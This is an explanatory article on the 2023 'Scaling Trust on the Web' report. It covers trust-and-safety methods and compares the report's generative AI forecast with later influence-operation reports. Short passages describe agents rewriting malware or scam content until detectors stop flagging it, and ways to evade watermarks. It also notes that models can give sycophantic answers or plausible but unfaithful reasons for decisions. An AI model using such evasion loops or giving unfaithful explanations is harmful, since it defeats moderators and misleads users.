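# The Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web and its report "Scaling Trust on the Web"

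## The task force and the field it studied

The Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web was a group of forty people from technology companies, universities, civil society groups and foundations who spent the first five months of 2023 studying how to make online services safer. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) ran it. DFRLab is part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on international affairs, and usually exposes disinformation using publicly available evidence. The Atlantic Council published the findings on 21 June 2023 as *Scaling Trust on the Web*, a main report with six annexes.

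### Why late 2022

DFRLab announced the project on 8 December 2022. Kat Duffy, who directed it, explained the timing in her opening note to the report by listing events from the last quarter of that year. Elon Musk had taken over Twitter. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that sets duties for online platforms on moderation, risk assessment and transparency, had come into force. Companies had released generative AI tools, which produce text, images, sound, video or code, to the public. A large cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed, and Meta, Accenture and Microsoft had partnered to build virtual workplaces.

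Generative AI probably mattered less at the start than this list suggests. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November, eight days before the announcement. The press release, the Atlantic Council's *DFRLab Democracy + Tech Initiative launches Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web* (2022), does not mention AI. It names social media, gaming, advertising technology and extended reality (virtual and augmented reality) as the industries to bring together. AI became a main concern only as the work went on.

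The other two events affected the project directly. Yoel Roth, who had led trust and safety at Twitter, and Lea Kissner, its former chief information security officer, became members of the task force. The DSA was turning good practices into legal requirements, such as letting users appeal moderation decisions, which well-resourced companies had previously offered voluntarily.

The stated starting date varies slightly. The executive summary dates the work from January to May 2023, while Duffy put the launch in February. The acknowledgments give "February 2022", which is clearly an error for 2023, since it falls ten months before the announcement.

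### Members and money

Duffy has a law degree and had worked at the US State Department and in nonprofits. According to her DFRLab staff biography, *Kat Duffy*, she had overseen more than $100 million in foreign assistance and philanthropic programmes. That background fits the report, which ended up being aimed mainly at foundations.

The industry members included safety and policy staff from Discord and Roblox; Camille François, who led trust and safety at Niantic, the maker of Pokémon Go; and Dave Willner, then head of trust and safety at OpenAI. Roth had moved to a fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley, and several other members worked at research centres at Harvard, Yale and Stanford. The members also included Mike Masnick, founder of the technology news site Techdirt, and Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan. The press release had promised that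 the task force would be global in scope. In the final list, four of the forty members were affiliated with organisations in Latin America, Africa or South Asia.

Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funded the project together with the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. Eli Sugarman, a fellow at Schmidt Futures, contributed to the annex on cybersecurity and generative AI and sat on the nine-person steering committee, which helped set the scope of the work and saw drafts before the rest of the task force. The Atlantic Council states that its donors do not determine a report's conclusions, and there is no sign that they did here. But the recommendations mostly ask foundations to spend more on this field, and several members led organisations that could expect to receive such money.

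The task force's members also included the chief executive of Spectrum Labs and a vice president of ActiveFence, two companies that sell safety tools. Both firms were among the fifteen "contributing organisations" that commented on the work. Duco Experts, a consultancy, carried out the initial research while its chief executive, Sidney Olinyk, sat on the steering committee. These executives knew the practical problems well, but they also stood to gain from advice to buy more tools and outside expertise. Nine of the fifteen contributing organisations had someone among the forty members, so the group's support provides less independent confirmation than its size suggests.

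### How the text came about

DFRLab's web page for the project, *Scaling trust on the web* (Atlantic Council, 2023), which has the same title as the report, describes how task force members and staff divided the work. Members gave strategic guidance, suggested experts to consult and commented on drafts. The staff did the rest through interviews, roundtables, themed discussions, briefings and document reviews. Their four aims were to map the problems that would persist whatever the technology, find where existing methods would fall short, identify points of agreement, and turn these into recommendations that someone could act on immediately.

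All meetings and interviews took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The staff then wrote a text that they say does not represent "the individual opinion of any member".

This method is useful for collecting knowledge that companies do not publish. A safety manager can describe how a review queue breaks down at a growing company without having the employer's lawyers clear each sentence. But the method is poorly suited to finding out how often something happens or whether a remedy works. The staff recorded no votes and few disagreements, so readers cannot tell whether "consensus" means that nearly all the members agreed or only most of them. Readers also cannot trace a claim to the person whose experience or commercial interest lay behind it. One point of consensus was that risk and harm would grow "at an exponential pace",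 but the staff gave no growth rate, and the claim is best read as a shared worry among people who know the subject.

The main report has eight findings, followed by recommendations and a list of open research questions. The annexes go into more detail, and different people wrote them in different ways.

| Annex | Subject | Writers or main contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The current state of trust and safety | Alex Feerst, Camille François, Sidney Olinyk, Charlotte Willner, Brittan Heller |
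| 2 | Open tools for trust and safety | Proteus Strategies |
| 3 | Children as holders of rights | Lauren Buitta, Emma Day, Riana Pfefferkorn, Leah Plunkett |
| 4 | The gaming industry | Rose Jackson, Kimberly Voll, Camille François, Sidney Olinyk |
| 5 | Disinformation on federated platforms | Yoel Roth and Samantha Lai |
| 6 | Lessons from cybersecurity, and a forecast for generative AI | Eli Sugarman, Michael Daniel, Camille François, Rumman Chowdhury, Dave Willner, Yoel Roth |

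Annex 2 gives the fullest account of its method. Proteus Strategies, the consulting firm of Derek Slater and Betsy Masiello, wrote the annex with Hewlett funding. The firm held five workshops, interviewed further experts and used data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In all, it drew on about fifty professionals from some of the largest platforms and many smaller ones, whom it called "only an initial sample".

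### What trust and safety means

Trust and safety is the work of anticipating, managing and reducing the harm that people may suffer through the use of an online service. The report's staff distinguished it from cybersecurity, the most closely related field, by where the danger comes from. A thief breaking into a dating app's servers to copy private messages is a matter for cybersecurity, but a man using an ordinary account on the same app to threaten a former partner is a matter for trust and safety, because he hasn't broken into anything.

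Content moderation, which means deciding what happens to particular posts, messages or accounts under a service's rules, is only one part of this work. The work also includes writing the rules, answering requests from the police, and checking new features for ways people might abuse them. The harms range from spam and counterfeit goods to child sexual abuse material. The services also vary widely, and include ride-hailing companies, which have to worry about what happens in the car.

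Online shopping and email attracted fraud and spam almost from the start, but Annex 1 dates the term "trust and safety" to roughly the fifteen years before 2023. The term came from American technology companies, which were the first to reach very large audiences and so the first to face these problems on a large scale. Their staff based their work on American ideas about harm, rights and acceptable speech, and applied it to users everywhere. For years they learned the job mostly from one another, in private.

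That had begun to change by the time the task force met. Practitioners had founded the Trust and Safety Professional Association in 2020, and at least four trust and safety conferences started in 2022. The staff estimated that more than a hundred thousand people work in the field. Most are content moderators, who work largely for contractors, in the United States and in countries such as Ireland, India, the Philippines and Kenya. Most of the people who appear at the conferences are not moderators.

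According to a footnote in the introduction, the task force's members reached no consensus that trust and safety was an adequate frame for the whole subject, or a better one than human rights, democracy, feminism or decolonisation. The frame affects which questions people ask. A safety team asks how to reduce harm on its company's product, while a human rights lawyer is more likely to ask what the company owes its users and who gave it the power to decide.

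Contributors to Annex 3, on children, warned that policies that start only from safety can violate a child's other rights. A law that lets parents read a teenager's messages, for example, may protect one child from a predator but expose another to an abusive father. Their warning is a fair criticism of the framing that the rest of the report relies on.

### One image, four stages

Proteus described daily trust and safety work as a loop with four stages: detection, enforcement, measurement and transparency. Suppose, for example, that a small forum for amateur photographers has six employees and no safety department. A user reports a picture of a naked woman and adds that the woman's former boyfriend seems to have posted it without her consent.

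The user has already done part of the detection by reporting the picture. Software can now use hash matching to check whether anyone has dealt with the same picture before. It computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known harmful files. StopNCII.org, a service run by a British nonprofit, keeps a list of hashes for intimate images shared without consent. The person in the picture creates the hash on her own device, and only the hash leaves it. The designers of hash functions try to make it impractical to rebuild a picture from its hash, so the forum can search for the image without having a copy.

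An exact hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so anyone can defeat it by re-saving the file at a lower quality. A perceptual hash is more forgiving because it depends on what the picture looks like. Facebook has released one called PDQ as open-source software. PDQ reduces an image to a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that describe its broad patterns of light and dark. It then writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others, which gives 256 ones and zeros, or bits. Here are sixteen of them for a picture on the list and for the picture on the forum:

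| Picture | Sixteen of the 256 bits |
|---|---|
| On the list | 1011 0010 1110 0101 |
| On the forum | 1011 0110 1110 0001 |

The two rows differ in two places. The PDQ documentation, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of software for the Go programming language, recommends treating two hashes as a match when they differ in 31 or fewer of their 256 places. If the complete hashes here differ in 14 places, they are well within that limit, and the forum's picture is very likely an altered copy of the one on the list.

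If the bits were random, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 places. The bits of real pictures' hashes are less random, and the limit for a match is a compromise. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures. Very plain images, such as a photograph of a blank wall, produce unreliable hashes, so PDQ gives each hash a quality score that software can use to discard the worst.

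A hash match shows only that a picture resembles something on a list. Whether that item belongs on the list depends on who runs it and how carefully, and one wrong entry can lead many platforms to remove a harmless picture. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so platforms can agree on what to include. Terrorist content has no universal definition. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry-backed body, keeps a shared list of hashes, but each member decides what to do about a match.

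Now suppose the woman has never heard of StopNCII.org and her picture is on no list. Hash matching finds nothing, so the forum has to use a classifier, a program that scores new content by how likely it is to break a rule. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled. It might score this picture 0.83 out of 1 for nudity. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether the woman consented, and a photographers' forum may well allow artistic nudes. Practitioners told Proteus that they had to customise such tools heavily. Many organisations that use Yahoo's open classifier for pornography treat its output as a first estimate and add their own checks.

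**Enforcement.** Next, the forum needs a rules engine, software that acts automatically on flagged content or sends it to a human reviewer. Staff might set it to remove any picture that matches the StopNCII.org list, and to hide any picture with both a user report and a score above 0.8 until someone reviews it. Everything else would wait in the ordinary queue. The reported picture meets the second condition, so the engine hides it and moves it to the front of the queue.

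A moderator opens the picture, perhaps first in a blurred, grey version to limit her distress. Platforms can attach a warning label to a post or show it to fewer people, but neither would help here, so she removes the picture and suspends the account. Feerst, a former head of trust and safety at the publishing platform Medium, called rules engines part of the "core plumbing" of the work. He told Proteus that each service needs its own rules but much of the machinery could be the same, which is one reason the firm saw a case for open tooling.

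**Measurement.** The forum records what it did and why. It adds the picture's hash to its own list so that the system can match the next copy without a user complaint. The staff can also use the records to check how well the system works. If moderators reviewed 200 pictures that the classifier had flagged in a month and agreed with it on 150, a quarter of its flags were wrong. The staff could retrain the classifier on the moderators' decisions or raise its threshold, though with a higher threshold it would miss more harmful pictures. They can't tell from these figures how many harmful pictures went up unflagged.

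**Transparency.** The forum sends the man who posted the picture a "statement of reasons" for its removal, as the DSA requires of hosting services. He may appeal, and the user who reported the picture may learn the outcome. Later the forum can publish totals, such as the number of pictures it removed under each rule. If an appeal showed that the woman had posted the picture herself, the moderators would have to restore it and delete its hash, or the detection software would remove it again the next time she uploaded it.

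The loop works less well when no single post is the problem. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually deceptive attempt to sway what a public believes or does, and each of its messages may be harmless on its own. Using François's distinction between content, behaviour and actors, Roth and Lai argued that investigators catch such campaigns mainly through behaviour and actors. On Twitter, an analyst could collect every post with an election hashtag, group the posts by internet address, and notice that a cluster of supposedly American accounts was posting from Russia.

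That method needs a view of the whole network, which nobody has on a federated platform such as Mastodon. Its separately run servers exchange posts, but each administrator holds full records only for local users. If a campaign spreads its accounts over several large servers, each administrator may see just one or two odd users among tens of thousands.

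## What the report said about generative AI

The task force's staff predicted that generative AI would both help and hinder content moderation. They set out this forecast in about two pages of the main report and repeated most of it, often word for word, in Annex 6. One of the contributors to that annex was Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter.

### Cheaper fakes and fuller queues

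The Atlantic Council staff expected generative AI to reduce the money, time and skill needed to make a convincing fake photograph or a few hundred fake comments. As a result, they expected fraud, spam and propaganda to become more common and look more real. They feared that the extra volume would overwhelm the people and software that check content.

This could happen at the photographers' forum described earlier. Hash matching finds only copies, but a man with an image generator can make a new fake nude of his former partner every time he posts. The forum would then have to rely on its classifier and moderators. The staff did not spell out this step, but it is a good reason to take their worry about overload seriously.

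The staff thought audio and video would be the least familiar danger, because people had learned to be critical of text online but not of video and images. The passage is muddled about still pictures, which it lists both among the things propagandists had long found easy to make and among the things people had not learned to question. The staff cited no survey or experiment showing that people are more critical of text.

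Other parts of the report describe more risks. Bullies could put a child's face into a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording of a real person. Fraudsters could imitate someone's voice in virtual reality. Companies whose games let players build their own content would have much more of it to check. Age checks that rely on a voice or a video might stop working.

At the Atlantic Council launch event, Chowdhury named elections as her main concern. She worried about people who set out to deceive, but also about ordinary people who share a fake because it looks real. She worried that the fake could shape their views even after they learn the truth.

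### What propagandists did with the tools

OpenAI regularly reports on the influence operations it finds among its users. Four of its 2026 publications can be compared with the forecast: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August), and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October).

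| Operation | Month | What the operators used ChatGPT for | What else they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | February | Editing status reports on campaigns against critics | Employed hundreds of staff and ran thousands of fake accounts |
| Network linked to Rybar, a Russian group | February | Translating posts and writing batches of short comments | Posted the comments from accounts that seemed to be in different parts of the world |
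| "Data Center Bandwagon", probably from China | June | Writing comments and making images that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity prices | Also targeted Chinese people living abroad |
| International Burke Institute, from Russia | August | Writing social media posts to promote a supposed think tank in Israel | Built a website of copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia |
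| "Dark Clark", from Russia | October | Writing reports to a superior and creating fake leaked documents | Hired researchers in Latin America who did not know whom they worked for |
| "Bogus Bylines", from Iran | October | Supporting seven invented Western journalists | Placed almost 100 articles under false names |

The forecast that production would become cheaper fits the evidence here well, since operators ordered comments in batches and had posts translated. The forecast that better fakes would make campaigns more effective fits much less well. In February OpenAI reported that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The company thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them was a more likely explanation than the use of AI. This was not an experiment, but posts from one batch share an author and a tool,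 so comparing them is more informative than comparing two separate campaigns.

"Dark Clark" supports the same conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated it Category 5 on a six-category scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its original audience, the first operation at that level that the company had disrupted. Yet in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, described them using the chatbot to update their bosses. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the fake research centre central to the operation published much original work by its unwitting employees. The Burke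 Institute campaign was also elaborate, but seems to have reached few people.

Roth and Lai's emphasis on behaviour and actors has proved a better guide than the main forecast, which mostly concerns content.

This evidence calls for caution, partly because OpenAI sees only its own users. Its model refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead without it. The same reports described running Chinese AI models on local machines, where no American company can monitor their use. Operators writing to their superiors also have a motive to exaggerate their success. OpenAI was not a neutral observer of the "Data Center Bandwagon" either, since it needs data centres. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) does give some grounds for blaming a Chinese network, such as prompts in Simplified Chinese.

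The companies also chose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, warns that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable ones its investigators found. The most important limit is that the companies can sometimes count views but can't tell from them whether anyone changed their mind. This evidence therefore doesn't settle Chowdhury's worry that fakes influence people even after a correction.

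**Fraud.** The staff's forecast looks stronger for scams, where AI can do more of the work. In a case that OpenAI called "Date Bait", a network probably based in Cambodia targeted young men in Indonesia:

1. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media adverts for a fake dating service and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining.
2. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman he wanted to meet and sent him to the messaging app Telegram.
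3. A mixture of human operators and automated messages built up his trust there. A "mentor" then pressed him to complete "tasks" that required larger and larger payments.
4. The scammers invented a final fee, took as much as they could, and blocked him.

The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures. Their supervisors spoke Chinese and their workers spoke Indonesian, so they also used ChatGPT to translate within the office. Translation was the most common use of ChatGPT in another scam, in which fake law firms offered to recover money that people had already lost to fraud. The task force's staff discussed how AI could help moderators with languages, but their forecast of harm did not mention how much it could help criminals who do not speak their victims' language.

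### Help for the moderators

Much of the hopeful part of the forecast concerns classifiers, which normally need many labelled examples. The AI company Cohere had proposed having people label a small set and a large language model (LLM) label the rest. Microsoft researchers had gone further and used an LLM to write examples of hate speech, which they labelled and used for training. OpenAI had used its GPT-4 model to develop classifiers for its own system's harmful outputs.

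The Atlantic Council staff thought generative AI could be especially useful for neglected languages. Practitioners had told Proteus that companies earning most of their money in English-speaking markets were unlikely to build good classifiers for other languages. A safety team could use generative AI to produce examples in one of these languages, label them and train a classifier in hours instead of weeks or months.

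This would help least in languages with few labelled examples, which need it most. They usually have little text online too, so the model has had less chance to learn them. It may write stilted insults, miss local slang and pass the same gaps on to the classifier. If the model also writes the test set, the classifier will score well despite those gaps. A team could avoid the worst of this by having native speakers write and label the test set, which costs far less than labelling all the training data.

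The staff also hoped that AI would look at the most disturbing material first, so that fewer people had to. Proteus's interviewees suggested that a model could take an enforcement action and explain it to both the platform and the user. It could also infer the rules implied by a set of past decisions. At the photographers' forum, a model could write a first draft of the statement of reasons for removing a picture. But a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision, so a user who appeals still needs a person to look at the picture again.

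Models have become good at applying a written policy, at least in tests. In 2026 Anthropic gave its models 600 prompts about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. Moderators need the same ability to block what breaks a rule and allow the rest.

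A real queue is harder, partly because most posts are harmless. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day and 1,000 of them break a rule. A classifier that correctly labels 99.8% of both harmful and harmless posts will catch 998 of the harmful ones, but it will also flag 1,998 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About two out of three flags will be wrong.

This arithmetic supports the staff's prediction that human moderation would remain "a critical component" of trust and safety. At the launch, Matt Soeth of Spectrum Labs said he had yet to come across any AI that did not need some human review. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called human review "a feature, not a bug", because many decisions depend on context. Soeth's argument gets weaker as models improve, while Givens's is more durable, especially if it includes the need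 for a person to answer for a decision. Still, the staff never said how many moderators would remain or what they would do, so a platform could dismiss nine in ten of its moderators without proving the prediction wrong.

### Claims about how the models work

Several of the staff's technical statements are wrong or too strong, and some conflict with other parts of the report.

"Scaling Trust on the Web" says that generative AI algorithms "rely on large language models", but many image generators don't. A diffusion model, the usual kind in 2023, starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges that fits a description. The component that turns the description into numbers need not be an LLM. This matters to safety teams because a method for teaching a chatbot to refuse requests won't necessarily work on an image generator that someone has downloaded.

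The staff also described LLMs as sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with the user. This is a problem for moderation because the model may agree too easily when a tired moderator asks, "This breaks our hate speech rule, doesn't it?" The staff added that LLMs have no internal model of truth. That goes too far, since a system without anything of the kind would struggle to answer factual questions as well as LLMs do. It is safer to say that nothing in their training guarantees true answers, and that their false answers can sound as confident as their true ones.

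The staff concluded that companies would have to retrain models whenever content policies changed, because models learn only up to a cut-off date. But Annex 6 also recommends LLMs for moderation because they can follow a set of instructions. A company that supplies its rules as instructions can change a rule by editing the text. Retraining is more useful for things that are hard to write down, such as how a community jokes.

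According to the main report, a biased LLM "is unable to detect and remove its own bias". Yet Annex 6 lists constitutional AI among the promising ways to improve models. In this method, which Anthropic developed, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and its developers then train it on the revised answers. This could hardly work if a model were unable to notice any of its own faults. It may well overlook some, particularly those shared by the people who wrote the principles, so the staff were right to ask for human audits.

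The staff reported that some developers were trying to remove abuse and personal information from data before training models on it. Research question 6.4 is whether this could make models less biased and less toxic. The case is strongest for personal information, since a model cannot reproduce a phone number that was never in its training data. For hate speech, cleaning has a drawback that the staff did not discuss. Microsoft's method works only if the model has learned to recognize hate speech, so a model trained only on cleaned text would moderate poorly. The cleaning software can also be biased. Proteus warned in Annex 2 that even a profanity classifier may suit some vulnerable communities better than others, and a developer who cleaned data with a bad classifier might delete ordinary speech from the communities it suits least.

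### Labels and what they miss

Research question 6.3 is how well watermarks and other marks of origin could help society adapt. A watermark is a pattern that a generator hides in a picture, a recording or the wording of a text. A provenance record is information attached to a file about who or what made it. The contributors to Annex 6 thought such tools "could play a powerful role" in helping people demand standards for synthetic media.

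Watermarks and provenance records both depend on cooperation. Someone who runs a model on a private computer can often switch the watermark off, and a screenshot does not keep the provenance record. The Chinese operators, who used local models, would have had little trouble getting around either. The short comments in the Rybar case were plain text, which people can copy without any file to carry a record.

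Even a perfect AI label would have missed much of the deception in "Dark Clark". Real people wrote much of the research centre's material in good faith, so a label would correctly have shown that no AI was involved. Readers in Latin America needed to know that Russians controlled the centre, which the label would not have shown.

Labels also do little against fake sexual images, which harm the person shown even when nobody believes they are real. The staff paid surprisingly little attention to this use of AI. Annex 3 mentions deepfakes of children in a single sentence about exploitation and bullying, while the main forecast is about deception. Around the start of 2026, users of X, formerly Twitter, got the platform's own chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised versions of photographs of real people, including minors, and many of these images appeared publicly on the site.

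### Chatbots and agents

The task force limited its work to online spaces that "bring people together", which excludes conversations between one person and a chatbot. The staff treated generative AI mainly as a source of content for other services, or as a tool for checking that content. Research question 6.2, on how AI might worsen existing harms or create new ones, was broad enough to include chatbots, but the staff did not develop the idea.

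At the launch, Chowdhury said that trust and safety would now need two layers, one at the companies that make the core models and another at the companies that build products on them. She doubted that the industry had organised itself this way.

By 2026 the companies making the models were doing a lot of this work, banning accounts, investigating networks and sharing what they learned with the authorities. A model developer can sometimes see a plan before any platform does, as OpenAI did with the campaign against Japan's prime minister. But it can do this only by examining what people type into a chatbot, and they often believe nobody else will read it. OpenAI identified some of the Cambodian scammers partly because they had asked for tax advice and listed their occupation as "scammer". Annex 3 discusses at length when a company may scan private messages between people, but the staff had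 no comparable discussion of private conversations with a chatbot.

They also did not foresee AI agents, programs that carry out a long series of actions towards a goal. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking espionage group whose agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software. If the products did, the agents rewrote the software and retested it until they no longer detected it. Criminals suspected of links to the ShinyHunters group used agents for nearly all the work of one theft, which collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

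These are cybersecurity cases, but anyone trying to get past a moderation system could use the same method. An agent could reword a scam advert or alter a fake profile until it passed the platform's classifier, and then start on the next one. Proteus had already warned that classifiers need constant upkeep because people keep trying to beat them, though in 2023 those people still had to do most of that work by hand.

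## The recommendations, their reception and their results

"Scaling Trust on the Web" closes with 42 recommendations in five thematic groups, followed by 20 research questions on AI, trust and safety, decentralised services and virtual reality. The staff set no budgets or deadlines for the recommendations and often didn't specify who should act. Recommendation 2.5, for example, calls for wellness programmes for people exposed to harmful content but doesn't specify whether platforms or their contractors should pay.

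Sorting the main ones by who would have to act makes them easier to judge:

| Who acts | What the staff asked for |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Research on what safety spending earns and what failures cost; university courses; flexible funding for civil society groups; a nonprofit "T&S Tooling Accelerator" to build and give away safety software |
| Companies | Tools that blur disturbing images; better treatment of contracted moderators; voluntary standards for vendors; ways for outsiders to report flaws in policies and enforcement |
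| Governments | Rules aimed at how platforms earn money; funding for the civil society groups that new laws require companies to consult |

### Why funders come first

Eleven of the recommendations begin with the word "Fund" or "Support", and only two are mainly for governments. Duffy said that many other groups were already writing principles and standards, so the task force looked for places where foundation money could have an immediate effect. The staff also thought that companies had too little reason to fix the problems and that governments were too slow, except when they wanted to censor or spy on people.

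Foundations can pay for things that are useful to everyone even though nobody would profit from them. They can also fund the early negotiations over a new body that industry might support later. These are good reasons for foundations to go first but weaker reasons to rely on them, because most grants end after a few years and a foundation that pays for a safety tool can't make a platform use it. The staff knew that such funding had limits, since research question 6.9 is about how current funding models hold civil society back.

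Some of the proposed research was meant to change investors' minds. Recommendation 1.4 suggests approaching limited partners, the pension funds and other institutions whose money venture capital firms invest. If limited partners asked about safety, the firms might start helping young companies with it.

The staff used the term "Global Majority" for people outside majority-white, wealthy countries and for marginalised people within those countries. They wanted civil society groups from the Global Majority to receive more than project grants. They recommended flexible funding that groups could spend on rent and salaries (4.1) and suggested places to live and work in Brussels, San Francisco or Washington (4.6). According to the Atlantic Council, these groups should help shape the field's theory as well as supply local case studies, because new problems often appear first in their countries.

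The recommendations for companies start with workers. Besides care for moderators, the staff wanted companies to keep employees' home addresses off easily accessible websites. The danger was real for at least one task force member, Roth, who had sold his home in the San Francisco Bay Area after harassment that followed a tweet by Musk. For contracted moderators, the staff asked for strict industry standards on pay and protection. But contractors compete on price, so a voluntary standard would put those that followed it at a disadvantage unless platforms wrote it into their contracts.

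The most practical request to governments is recommendation 4.4, which concerns payment for outside experts. A law may require a platform to consult such experts about risks, and a group with three employees may then spend weeks advising a rich company without pay. Someone should pay for that time, but the staff did not say who. If the platform pays the group directly, the group has a reason to criticize it less. A public fund, perhaps financed by a levy on platforms, would reduce that problem.

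### What cybersecurity could lend

The staff took cybersecurity as a model because it had grown from a closed technical community into a profession with its own courses, conferences and journalists. They also listed its mistakes: experts had blamed users for too long, governments had used security as an excuse for secrecy, and insurance had improved companies' defences less than policymakers hoped. Four of the recommendations copy particular cybersecurity institutions, none of which transfers easily.

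Recommendation 3.2 proposes centres for sharing information about online harms, perhaps beginning with elections. They would be similar to Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which let companies in one industry warn each other about attacks. For example, a bank that receives malicious software can send the other members the software's hash and the internet address it came from, so that they can block both. The members have little to disagree about because none of them wants the software.

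Warnings about people are harder to share. Suppose a platform bans a man for posting a picture of a fake ballot paper and sends his email address to other platforms. If the picture was satire, he may lose accounts on services where he never posted it. Proteus wrote in the Atlantic Council's *Building Open Trust and Safety Tools* (2023), the published form of Annex 2, that sharing intelligence while respecting privacy was challenging, and that a sharing institution would need the trust of many different groups. The firm also described a fear of "content cartels", in which everyone adopts the easiest shared database and its contents become the rule for the whole internet.

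Elections were therefore probably the wrong place to start, since the parties disagree about which statements are lies. Sharing works better for child sexual abuse, where there is far less to dispute. Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety* (2026) mentions Lantern, a programme through which platforms exchange warning signs about child safety, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism's work on incidents of mass violence. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, runs Lantern. Both efforts resemble what the staff proposed, but there is no evidence that either came from the report, and the Forum predates it by several years.

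Recommendation 2.15 is to create a common rubric for harms, inspired by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Security teams use that system to score a software flaw from 0 to 10 by answering fixed questions about it. Under version 3.1, a flaw scores 9.8 if anyone can easily use it to take complete control of the program over the internet, without logging in or tricking a user. If a user has to click on something first, the score falls to 8.8.

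Two engineers who test the same flaw will usually agree on the answers. With a threatening message, the answers depend on who the recipient is and whether the sender knows where the recipient lives. A formula would also need weights to compare, for example, one teenager being blackmailed with ten thousand people seeing a racist joke. Those weights would be moral judgements, and people in different countries would choose different ones. A more modest rubric could still help a platform decide which threats its moderators should read first.

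Recommendation 3.1 is modeled on bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report security flaws. A platform could pay someone who discovers that a gang can get any account suspended by filing false reports. Chowdhury's team at Twitter tried something similar in 2021, offering prizes for finding bias in the software that cropped pictures. Twitter had published the code, so contestants could test it on their own computers.

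Most harms on a platform are harder to test from outside. A researcher may need fake accounts, which platforms usually forbid, and in some areas even possessing the evidence is a crime. People may also disagree about the fix. A company can fix a password leak without upsetting anybody, but if it removes more borderline hate speech, it will also remove more legitimate speech. Payments would work best for faults in procedures, such as the false reports.

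The skills framework transfers best from cybersecurity to trust and safety. The US government publishes a list of cybersecurity jobs with the tasks and knowledge each requires, and the task force asks for an equivalent for trust and safety work (recommendation 2.12). It also recommends professional certificates (2.10), but these cost money and could keep out experienced moderators in Nairobi or Manila. The task force's members raised this risk themselves and proposed long-term studies of whether such requirements reduce diversity (2.14). It would have been wiser to study this effect before promoting the certificates.

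According to Discord, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has adopted a new international standard written by the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group. The standard continues the Partnership's work on its assessment framework, which it published before the task force existed. The Partnership was also one of the task force's fifteen contributing organisations. The standard covers companies' practices and doesn't certify individual workers.

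The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Free Trust and Safety Teaching Resources* describes a course with 13 core modules and exercises that include building a moderation bot. The course resembles the model curricula in recommendation 2.8, but the staff had already cited the consortium behind the materials in a footnote.

### Friendly first reactions

The Atlantic Council presented the report in Washington on the day it appeared, with further events planned in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Two panels discussed generative AI and national security. Of the eight panellists and moderators, five were members of the task force and a sixth, Soeth, was a contributing expert. The other two were Givens and Michèle Flournoy, a co-founder of the consultancy WestExec Advisors.

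Masnick praised the report in Techdirt's *Important And Needed New Report* (2023), especially the annex on children's rights. He disclosed that he had attended a few meetings and commented on early drafts. His praise is more credible because the organisers had told him from the beginning that he would never have to approve the result, which he said was key to his agreeing to take part.

Slater and Masiello promoted their own annex in a second article, Techdirt's *To Foster Competition In Social Media, Invest In Open Source Trust And Safety Tools*. They added the argument that new safety laws make it more expensive to start a social network, so without cheap tools such laws could protect the largest companies from competition. In August, Wittes, Jackson and François (2023) discussed the report in *Can We Build a Trustworthy Future Web?*, an episode of the Lawfare podcast. Benjamin Wittes,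 the host, had not been on the task force, but both of his guests had served on its steering committee.

Most notices from outside the project were summaries. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, listed the findings and recommendations. It also said that the group considered both governments and philanthropies "uniquely capable" of bringing about change, although the staff had said this only of philanthropy. *Building Trust and Safety Online*, a short notice from the Homeland Security Digital Library, was also descriptive. None of these pieces tested the report's evidence or questioned whether foundations were the right audience. They show that the report reached people who were already interested in the subject, but they do not independently support its conclusions.

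### From an annex to ROOST

The clearest result is Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit that develops and gives away safety software. Its history starts in 2018, when Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that scanned content for abuse and spam. Twitter cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* (2025). The chat company Discord was one of those customers and had to build its own system.

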